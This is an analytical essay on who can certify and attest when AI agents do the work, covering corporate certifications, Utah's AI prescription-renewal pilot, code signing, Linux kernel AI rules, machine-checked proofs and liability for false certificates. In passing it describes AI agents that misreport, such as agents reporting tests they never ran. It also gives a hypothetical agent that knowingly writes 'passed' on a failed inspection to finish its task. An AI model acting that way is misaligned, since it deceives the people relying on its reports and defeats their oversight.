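Section 302 requires the officers to maintain a system that brings important information to them, and to find out whether it works. It doesn't require them to check every invoice, which no chief executive of a large company could do. An AI agent that matches payments to invoices can be part of that system. But if the chief financial officer never asks how often the agent matches them incorrectly, she has not evaluated her controls, and her certificate is false even if every figure in the report is right.

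The external auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. The auditor must first obtain reasonable assurance, which the profession defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. In the United States, the audit firm signs in its own name and names the partner in charge in a separate filing. In the United Kingdom, the responsible partner signs personally, on the firm's behalf.

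American auditing practice is a useful precedent for AI because an organisation gives the certificate, and a regulator can fine it or bar it from auditing listed companies. But the audit firm's standing depends on the qualified people who plan the audit and review the evidence. It also depends on independence, so a firm may not keep the books it audits. If a company used an AI model for its bookkeeping and its auditor used the same model to look for errors, the model might miss the same errors both times, even though the two firms were separate.

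### Prescriptions and refusals to pay

Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug", and lets the states decide who that is. For controlled substances, such as opioids, a federal regulation also requires the prescription to have a legitimate medical purpose and the practitioner to issue it in the usual course of professional practice. Renewing a prescription also requires judgement, because the patient may have developed a kidney problem or started another drug since the last one.

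Insurers make clinical judgements when they refuse to pay for treatment because it isn't medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. An insurer can still let software approve claims, because the patient then gets the treatment and a mistake costs the insurer money. The law can't ensure that the clinician considers the case before refusing.

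### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has made the main exception to these rules. Its AI office can suspend regulations for a company that wants to test a product, and in January 2026 it let the health company Doctronic start using AI to renew prescriptions. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes the programme as the first in the country to authorise autonomous renewals.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lists 192 medicines, ranging from melatonin and vitamin E to several antidepressants, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The AI may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

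A patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds medication histories. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent laboratory tests and symptoms. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal marked as coming from an AI system. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it must refer the patient to a doctor.

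Under the agreement, Doctronic's doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go out, renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they go out, and then 5–10% each month. But Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. If those are the nine classes listed in the agreement, the test would be far more cautious, with 2,250 advance reviews.

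The agreement also refers to a "named prescriber", a clinician whose name goes on the renewal. The state promises not to discipline clinicians who rely on the AI and only supply their names, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. The name may be there because Utah could not waive the federal requirement for a licensed practitioner. A pharmacist who sees a doctor's name on a prescription can normally assume that somebody used judgement and can lose a licence over it, but in the trial's final phase neither would be true for most renewals.

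Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, and the company must protect the state offices involved from claims. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic has what it calls a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises a JAMA Internal Medicine article on the company's terms of service, which denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The insurance is less useful if such terms make it hard for patients to bring a claim. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the trial.

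### What the results show so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 that a doctor would not have. The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. According to the state's slides, the system was generally too cautious, and reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the 65 would therefore be cases on which doctors disagree.

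Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic, using records that journalists obtained from the state, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. Doctors may also have reviewed requests that the AI completed, because they were still reviewing every order in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Most of the evidence so far is about an AI system that drafts renewals for doctors, not one that issues them alone.

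In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused, saying that a doctor still approved every renewal. That addressed the trial as it stood in April, but not its final phase. The American College of Physicians wrote that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently, and that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability".

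The most specific criticism comes from the JAMA Internal Medicine paper, which found no public evidence that the software had access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Patients on levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, need periodic blood tests. If a patient wrongly remembers that her last test was normal, the AI may follow its guidelines perfectly and still renew the wrong dose. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office considered whether the trial should require access to health records, and noted that doctors also often renew prescriptions with incomplete information. The slides mention improved requirements for records. The patient's own doctor gets no alert about a renewal, though Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) notes that Doctronic sends the data to Surescripts, where connected record systems can access it.

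Utah has expanded the experiment without waiting for the final phase. It has authorised a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In October it added three more trials, one covering first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so even good results on renewals would be little evidence of how well an AI can issue one.

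In both Utah and California, software can approve a request, but a person has to make any refusal. This protects patients in California because the worst result of a mistaken approval there is an unnecessary payment, but in Utah a mistaken approval can put someone on the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

### If the system is as accurate as the professional

Doctronic's case for the trial rests largely on a claim about accuracy. The same argument can be made for every profession in this section, that a system should be allowed to certify if it makes no more mistakes than a licensed person. In much of rural Utah, the alternative to having a machine renew a prescription may be no renewal, and a patient who stops taking her blood pressure tablets gains nothing from her doctor's accountability. Professional bodies also have an interest in keeping the work for their members.

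Accuracy is difficult to establish, however. Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study in which its AI and human clinicians chose matching treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. The cases were urgent-care consultations rather than renewals, and the company's chief executive was one of the study's authors. Agreement is also weak evidence about rare, serious harm. If renewals seriously harmed 1.2% of patients, the chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 250 would still be about one in twenty. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 400.

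New doctors haven't proved their safety on thousands of renewals either. The state relies on examinations and years of supervised work because a person who does well in them can usually handle unfamiliar cases too. That inference is less safe for software. Utah's slides suggest, as one long-term possibility, that AI could go through a comparable process: federal evaluation of its training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.

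Even a perfectly accurate system might not give relying parties what the certificate promises. American courts have disagreed under Rule 11 about whether a sound complaint excuses a lawyer's failure to investigate. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld sanctions against lawyers who had copied another lawyer's complaint and relied on his research. It held that a failure to inquire breaks the rule even if the complaint turns out to be sound. Two years later, the appeals court for the western states held that a lawyer who files a well-founded complaint should not be sanctioned merely for failing to investigate first.

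The western court's view makes sense if the aim is to keep bad claims out of court. But a judge who receives a brief doesn't yet know whether it is sound, so the signature is useful to her as assurance that someone has checked it. An accurate AI could provide a similar assurance if its operator could show what it had checked and how often it was wrong. The certificate should describe this as an assurance about a process.

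A professional also brings a licence, exposure to discipline and insurance. Insurance is the easiest of these for an operator to provide, and Doctronic has bought it. A state should then forbid terms of service that keep patients from collecting on it.

A licence has to come from the state, and Utah's agreement covering Doctronic's AI does not grant one. Under it, the state only promises not to act against the AI for lacking a licence. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, believes Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. But if the AI performs badly, the state can cancel the trial and has no licence to suspend or standard of professional conduct to enforce. The regulation of audit firms suggests a better arrangement, in which the operator registers, submits to inspections and names a qualified person who is responsible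 for the system.

Discipline is the hardest to replace. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to refuse a doubtful renewal when she is deciding on it. An operator faces the same pressure only across all its cases, and it may find that paying for a few mistakes is cheaper than preventing them. It can also set the system to approve more renewals without any individual clinician signing off on the change. A named medical director who had authority over those settings, and could lose her licence for setting them recklessly, would restore part of what the trial removes. She could honestly certify how the system works, though she could not vouch for each patient.

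Renewals of low-risk drugs are a reasonable place to try this, since the questions are fairly standard and later blood tests or hospital visits can reveal mistakes. The prescription should then name the system and its operator, not a doctor who never saw the patient. The same approach would not work for Section 302 certificates, however good the software becomes, because the chief executive certifies that she has reviewed the report herself, and even a more careful review by an agent cannot make that true.

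## Code signing, build records and proofs

Software publishers have let machines sign their products for years. When a company releases an update, the computer that turns source code into installable files (the build server) often signs it in the company's name, and no employee opens the finished file first. Customers accept this because the signature certifies much less than an engineer's seal does.

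### What a signed release proves

To sign its software, a publisher first gets a code-signing certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the publisher's identity and vouches for its public key. Since 2023, industry rules have required the publisher to keep the matching private key in a hardware device that prevents it from being copied. When a user opens the installer, the operating system checks the signature and shows either the publisher's name or a warning.

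In an automated release, a developer approves the last change and gives the code a version number. The build server then fetches the code, compiles it, runs the tests and sends the result to the device to be signed. Like any digital signature, this one shows only that something with access to the publisher's key signed exactly this file, not that the program is safe or that anyone at the company looked at it.

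The attack on SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, showed that software with a valid signature can still contain malicious code. Intruders got into the company's build system and had it swap one source file for their own version during compilation. In 2020 SolarWinds signed the infected updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The signatures were valid because the files did come from SolarWinds and nobody had altered them after signing.

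A publisher that uses one key for years also has to guard it for years. Sigstore, a free service that the Linux Foundation announced in 2021 with Google, Red Hat and Purdue University, uses keys that last for minutes instead:

1. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys and logs in through an existing account, for instance at GitHub, a site that hosts code.
2. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account for ten minutes.
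3. The software signs the file, enters the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit, and throws the private key away.
4. Anyone who later checks the file can confirm from the log that the signing took place within the ten minutes.

In an automated release, the certificate identifies the project's repository and the script that ran the release, rather than a person, so a user can accept only files that this script signed and reject any that a developer signed on a laptop. But an intruder who takes over the repository can run the script too. The log then helps only if the project's owners check it for releases they didn't make.

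### Records of how a file came about

A provenance record is a signed, machine-readable record of where a piece of software came from and what process built it. Users can learn from it which source code went into the file, which they can't learn from a signature alone.

In-toto, a framework that began at New York University, provides a common format for such records. Each statement identifies a file by its hash and attaches one kind of claim to it, such as a description of the build or a test result. A project can also publish a plan that lists its release steps and the keys that may be used to sign for each one, so users can see whether somebody skipped a step.

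SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grew out of Google's internal practice, specifies what a build record should contain and how hard it should be to fake. At level 1 the record exists, but a developer could have made it up. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3 the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the project's build script. At this level, an AI agent that edits the script could change the build but couldn't forge its record.

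A typical build record is a claim that a named service ran the script `release.yml` on one exact version of the source code and obtained a file with a given hash. The service observed all of this itself, but it did not observe who wrote the code, whether they had the right to, or whether the program does anything harmful.

The record can also be wrong if the service that produces it is compromised. At SolarWinds, a record from the compromised build system would have listed the clean source code, even though the file was built from the intruders' version. The best defence is a reproducible build, in which a second machine compiles the same source and gets an identical file. Users then don't have to trust either machine alone.

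With AI agents, the weak point is the approval of changes, before the build. If a project releases every approved change automatically, an agent with permission to approve changes can get the publisher's signature onto code that nobody has read. The signature would still show that the code came from the publisher and had not been altered since it was signed, but a customer would be mistaken to assume that someone at the company had vouched for the code.

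### The Developer Certificate of Origin

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, make a statement that no build server could make from its own records. The project introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin, or DCO, in 2004, after a software company claimed that Linux contained its code. Someone who submits a patch, as developers call a proposed change, certifies one of these:

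- she created it, wholly or partly, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- it is based on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence gives her the right to submit it;
- another person who certified one of these gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

She certifies this by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with her name and email address to the patch. Despite the name, the line is plain text and involves no cryptography. Git, the program that developers use to record changes, adds it if they type one extra option. An agent working on a developer's computer can type the same option, and the line will look the same.

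A contributor who signs the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) certifies that she has the right to submit the code. She usually knows relevant facts that don't appear in the code, such as whether she wrote the patch at work, whether her employer has agreed to release it and whether she copied part of it from another program. An AI model generally cannot determine whether a function it has produced matches something in its training data.

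### The kernel's rule for AI agents

*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, prohibits agents from adding the Signed-off-by line because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Another page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it.

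The word "legally" is too strong as a general claim, since a company can also warrant that it owns some code. The better argument is that an agent has nothing to lose by signing and usually doesn't know where its code came from.

The rest of the current text is a procedure for agents that look for bugs. The agent must try to write a reproducer, a short program that triggers the bug, and must stop if the bug is not real. Otherwise it must write a fix, build it and test it. If it could not produce a reproducer, or could not build or test the fix, it must say so explicitly, because the kernel's maintainers, who review and accept patches, "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports". The agent then leaves everything for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

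This division of the work is sensible. The agent can observe whether a test ran, so it can report that, although agents sometimes report tests they never ran. Someone who will have to answer a busy maintainer's questions should decide whether to send them the report.

### The tag that nobody used

The kernel's policy originally included a second rule, about disclosure, which lasted less than a year. It came out of a meeting of senior maintainers in Tokyo in December 2025. According to LWN's *Leading items*, the maintainers broadly agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools in some way. Steve Rostedt worried that, years after the kernel had accepted a model's code, a court might rule that the model violated copyright, which would force a large cleanup. Ted Ts'o replied that developers could already submit code without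 their employers' permission, and that this had almost never come up. Greg Kroah-Hartman thought the existing sign-off should cover the legal side.

Sasha Levin, who led the discussion, then drafted the policy. Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and the model version. He had told the meeting he would not try to enforce it, but he expected models to comply once the rule was in the documentation. The README, which newcomers read first, gained a notice, beginning with the word "CRITICAL", that any "LLM or AI-powered coding assistant" must read and follow the policy before contributing. The policy shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

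In July 2026 the maintainers shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. In the discussion of the new wording, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted the tag on 706 changes in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He wanted the project to either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

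In the next version, the share of changes with the tag rose to only about 10% (1,884 of 18,533), according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors were using language models. Some had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. On 8 October the maintainers met in Prague and agreed to drop the tag. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and suggested putting that in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

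Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision by arguing that developers should understand their code, whatever tools they use. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported on 16 October that the project had not yet merged the change. The tag has since disappeared from the online documentation, but the ban on agents' sign-offs remains.

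It is hard to tell from these figures whether the models complied, as Levin hoped they would. Some models may have ignored the rule, but people may also have deleted the tag or pasted in code from a chatbot that never saw the documentation. A more basic flaw was that a patch without the tag looked exactly like one written by hand. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, which would at least have been a positive statement that somebody could be caught lying about.

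The sign-off rule is easier to enforce because maintainers can refuse any patch that lacks the line. But they cannot tell whether a person typed the line or read the code first. If guesses of 90%, like Airlie's, are roughly right, many sign-offs now cover code that a model helped write, and their value depends on reviews that nobody else saw.

Other projects have been stricter. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, a separate operating system, classes such code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. Neither project can reliably detect AI-generated code, so both rules depend on contributors' honesty, like the kernel's tag. An advantage of NetBSD's rule is that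 honest contributors have to raise the question of where the code came from before it is added.

### A copied patch

Suppose a small open-source project makes an image decoder, uses the DCO and releases new versions automatically. A contributor asks her agent to make the decoder faster. The agent writes a 40-line function, runs the tests and reports that they pass. She reads the code, is satisfied that it works and adds her sign-off. The maintainer accepts the patch unchanged and adds his own, and that night the build server compiles and signs version 2.4. A month later, a company shows that the function is a close copy of one in its own program, published under a licence that forbids reuse.

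Between them, the agent, the two people and the project's computers made six statements:

| Statement | Whose it was | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass. | The agent's report to the contributor | True |
| I have the right to submit this code. | The contributor's | False |
| Someone who certified this code gave it to me, and I have not changed it. | The maintainer's | True |
| The build service made this file from this source code. | The build service operator's | True |
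| This file came from the project, and nobody has altered it since. | The project's, through its signing key | True |
| You may reuse version 2.4 under our open-source licence. | The project's | False for those 40 lines |

The contributor believed her statement, but it was false. The option she relied on does not include the words "to the best of my knowledge", so her good faith doesn't make the statement true. The option for earlier work includes those words, but she didn't know of any earlier work.

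It is less clear that she could have signed truthfully even if the function had been original. She wrote none of it, so it is a stretch to say that she created it "in whole or in part". She also could not use the option for code from someone else, because another person must have certified that code, and the agent is not a person and is not allowed to certify anything. The kernel's guidelines deal with this by treating AI as one more tool, and they state that the DCO has long covered tool-generated contributions.

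That reasoning works well for a script that changes an outdated function call in 300 files, because the developer knows where the new text came from. Nobody may know where a model's output came from, and reading the code closely won't show whether it was copied, since copied code can be good code. The agent could help by searching public code for close matches and telling the contributor what it had searched and found. This would not prove that the function was original, but it would give her a better basis for signing.

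The true statements become useful once someone discovers the copying. Build records let the project work out which releases contain the function, so it can withdraw them. They don't help it find other patches by the same model, because they begin with the source code and don't record its author. LWN reported during the 2025 debate that this was why the kernel developer Kees Cook had come to see a use for tags.

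LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that attacks the October decision, warns that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. That is a loss in principle, but a tag on a tenth of the patches would have missed most cases. The coding tool could record its use automatically, using in-toto's format, which would work better than relying on contributors to admit it.

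### Proofs that anyone can recheck

The image decoder's users have to take the contributor's word about where the code came from, but anyone can verify the reasoning in a machine-checked proof by running the checker on their own computer. The author writes a theorem and a proof in small steps, using the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq, and the checker tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. If an AI agent got a step wrong, the checker rejects the proof, regardless of who the agent was working for.

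People have used such checkers on difficult problems for decades. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of the four-colour theorem about colouring maps. The original 1976 proof relied on computer calculation, and Georges Gonthier completed a version of about 60,000 lines for Rocq in 2005. Checked proofs about software have been rare because they took so much expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

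With AI models, these proofs take much less work to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). In some cases it first had to patch bugs that it had found. Users of these libraries can run the checker and make sure that the proof does not depend on an unproved assumption, without having to judge Claude's honesty. Lean, for example, lets an author mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", but it gives a warning and can list every assumption that a theorem depends on.

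She also has to read the theorem, since the checker confirms only that the proof establishes what the theorem states. One of Anthropic's results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a strong guarantee, because ordinary testing tries only some of the possible inputs. But a real program may do several things at once, receive larger inputs or use the library in ways the test programs don't. It could also leak a password without a memory error.

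An agent can prove a theorem that doesn't establish what it was asked to prove. Suppose it has to prove that its sorting program works, and it proves only that the output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this theorem. The agent should also have proved that the output contains the same items as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, because the proof is valid.

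How hard a theorem is to judge depends mostly on how much there is to read. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced a computer-checkable version of a 129-page proof that originally took months to verify. The theorem fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader who knows some algebra can see at once that this is the right statement. A theorem about memory errors needs definitions of the computer's memory, the programming language and what counts as an error, and a mistake in any of these can make the result weaker than it looks.

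One way to reduce the reading is to write a single specification for a whole class of tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* applied this to translating material from Rocq into Lean. People defined a correct translation once, and the computer could then check each new translation against that definition without further human effort. Theorem Labs reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. A mistake in the shared definition would affect every result that relies on it, so the definition deserves much more scrutiny than any single theorem would get.

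People still have to read and check proofs that have no computer-checkable version. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, put the share that came with computer-checkable proof code at about 45%, which left roughly 400 for people to check by reading. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A proof checker rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, but a person reading a long proof may miss it.

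An agent can therefore publish a checked proof without anyone vouching for it, provided that people can read the theorem and its assumptions. Announcing the proof requires more care. Calling a library's code "secure" on its website because Claude proved a theorem about memory errors relies on a judgment that memory errors are the danger that matters, which is not part of the proof. It would be more accurate to describe what the theorem covers, including the limit on input size.

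## Who answers when an attestation is false

A builder is putting up a small block of flats with borrowed money. The lender pays in stages and will release the next $400,000 once the builder certifies that the framing has passed the city's inspection. The builder leaves its paperwork to a document service, whose AI agent runs on another company's model. The agent finds the entry "Framing inspected 12 May, corrections required" on the city's website, but sends the lender a certificate in the builder's name stating that the framing passed inspection on 12 May. Nobody at the builder or the service reads the certificate. The lender pays, the builder goes out of business in July, and the lender recovers only $150,000 by selling the unfinished building, a loss of $250,000.

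No person lied here. The lender can try to recover the money from the builder (the agent's principal), the service that deployed the agent or the developer of the model. All of them will answer that the lender could have checked the city's website.

### Breach of contract

The lender's easiest claim is for breach of contract, because the lender doesn't have to prove what anybody knew. In a typical loan agreement the borrower promises that its certificates will be true, so a false one is a breach even if the borrower was honest and careful. The builder chose the software and set it to work, so the certificate is the builder's, just as the order for 100 sacks was the baker's.

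But a claim against a company with no money is worth little, and the builder already owed the $400,000. The lender will therefore turn to the builder's owner, who may have guaranteed the loan. In US commercial property lending, such guarantees often make the owner personally liable only for listed misconduct, including fraud and intentional misrepresentation. So the lender may have to prove that someone knew the attestation was false to collect from the owner, even though it can win its contract claim against the builder without proving this.

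The lender has no contract with the service or the developer. The builder could sue the service under its own contract, but software companies commonly cap or exclude their liability for such losses. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that terms between vendors and businesses do not bind consumers or regulators (summarised in CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). The lender never agreed to these terms either, so it can still sue the service for carelessness. Courts may also scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent.

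### Careless statements

Under the usual US rule on negligent misrepresentation, a business is liable if it carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their transactions and they lose money by justifiably relying on it. They have to prove that the business failed to take reasonable care, which is much easier than proving that it knew the information was false.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, was an early ruling on how this applies to AI. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which allowed no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which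 decides small claims online.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

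The decision does not bind any court, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so a better-defended case might have gone differently. But the reasoning applies well to the builder, because the tribunal did not have to ask what the chatbot, or anyone at Air Canada, knew about the answer.

Later decisions mostly point the same way. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". An American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its AI tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. CPI notes that a vendor could therefore face direct liability alongside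 its customer.

In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia brought by a radio host after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit had accused the host of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the claim, and OpenAI had warned users that its output could be wrong. Neither fact would help against the lender, which believed the certificate and saw no warning. People who receive a document from the agent don't see the disclaimer on the builder's screen.

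### The service and the model developer

Courts limit who can sue over a careless statement, because information can spread to any number of people. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that auditors who carelessly certified a company's accounts owed no duty of care to a lender they didn't know about. Judge Cardozo feared that a single mistake could otherwise expose them to unlimited claims from an unlimited number of people. Many American courts now extend the duty to a limited group who the supplier of the information knows will use it.

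The document service probably falls within that rule, because it sells a product that sends certificates to lenders. It could have required a person to approve each certificate, or blocked any certificate when the city's page did not show the result "passed". If it did neither, the lender has a good case that it was careless.

The lender would find it much harder to hold the model's developer liable. The developer supplied a general tool, knew nothing of this loan and had no say in whether anyone checked the result. The lender might instead argue that the model was a defective product. A court let such a claim proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI* against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. But American product liability law mainly covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself,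 and the lender has lost only money.

### The lender who did not check

The lender could have found the entry on the city's website in two minutes. In many states, a court can reduce damages for negligent misrepresentation by the claimant's share of the fault. If a jury found the lender 30% at fault, the lender would recover $175,000 instead of $250,000. In a fraud claim, the lender's carelessness generally does not reduce the damages, though the lender can't rely on a statement it could see was false.

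The German court's answer to the argument that users can check for themselves is weaker here than in a consumer case, because a construction lender is a professional and often sends its own inspector before paying. But a certificate is useful because it saves the recipient from checking everything. If the lender lost its whole claim for trusting the certificate, the builder's promise would mean nothing, so sharing the loss is better.

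There may have been no person involved at the lender either. Even if its software released the $400,000 as soon as the certificate arrived, the better view is that the lender relied on the statement when it set its system to pay on receipt of a certificate. The builder might argue that nobody relied on it, but by the same reasoning the builder made the statement when it set its agent to send one, and courts should apply that reasoning to both parties.

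### Fraud when nobody knew

A finding of fraud would let the lender claim on the owner's guarantee and might allow punitive damages. The lender would have to prove that a statement of material fact was false, that it was made knowingly or recklessly and with the intention that the lender rely on it, and that relying on it caused a loss. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords defined the state of mind required for fraud as knowing that a statement is false, not believing it to be true, or not caring whether it is true.

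The builder's staff never saw the statement, the service's staff had never heard of the building, and the developer's staff had never heard of either company. Perjury law has the same gap because it also depends on what a person believed.

Companies commit fraud through people, and the law can hold one person liable for another's lie. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), a couple had renovated and sold a house as business partners, and one of them had concealed defects from the buyer. The US Supreme Court held that the other partner could not use bankruptcy to escape the debt, although she was unaware of the fraud. But her liability depended on a fraud her partner had committed. If software is only its user's tool, there is no second person whose fraudulent intent the law could attribute to the builder.

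The lender might try to prove knowledge by combining what different people knew. Somebody at the service knew that the agent sometimes misread government websites, and the builder's site manager knew that the inspector had complained about the framing. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected an instruction that would have let a jury combine pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees into a company's guilty knowledge. The lender's argument is even weaker, because the people who held the knowledge worked for two different companies.

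The agent arguably knew, since its log shows that it read the words "corrections required". If a human assistant had read them, the law would normally treat the builder as knowing what the assistant knew. Treating users as knowing what their agents recorded would be fair in the $9 laptops case, where the user would otherwise keep the gain from a mistake that the agent had noticed. It is less fair as a basis for fraud when the agent has misread the page, because a human assistant who did the same would be careless, not dishonest.

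The difficult case is an agent whose log shows that it understood the entry and wrote "passed" anyway to finish its task. A human assistant who did that would have committed fraud. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, on the broader problem of agents that act on their own. He warned that they could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The lender would still have its contract and negligence claims, but the builder's owner would escape the fraud exception in the guarantee.

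### Recklessness

The usual reply is that the builder knew enough for fraud even though it didn't know this certificate was false. A certificate normally implies that whoever gives it has some basis for it. If the builder knew that nobody had checked the inspection result, it may have known that it lacked that basis, and American courts can treat that as fraud. In *Ultramares* itself, the court dismissed the lender's negligence claim but allowed a fraud claim to go to trial, because the auditors had certified something as true to their own knowledge when they might have had no such knowledge.

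The builder will answer that it had a basis, because the agent had been right about the last 200 certificates. If that is true, the builder's confidence was honest. The lender's claim is much stronger if it can show that the builder received a warning. Suppose the agent had already reported two failed inspections as passed in March, and the builder left the settings unchanged because approving each certificate by hand was tedious. The builder would then have known about that particular risk and carried on.

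Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, makes a broader version of this argument about agents that hack computer systems. He says that only the first company whose agent did so can claim not to have known it was possible (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Applying that rule to certificates would go too far, because everybody knows that AI agents make mistakes, and every false statement by an agent would become fraud by its user. Knowing that some certificates will be false is different from knowing that this kind of certificate, from this system, is often false.

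The US False Claims Act depends on the same distinction. Suppose a federal programme had insured the loan and the lender claimed its $250,000 from the government. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to do so. The defendant owes three times the government's loss, here $750,000, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove intent to defraud.

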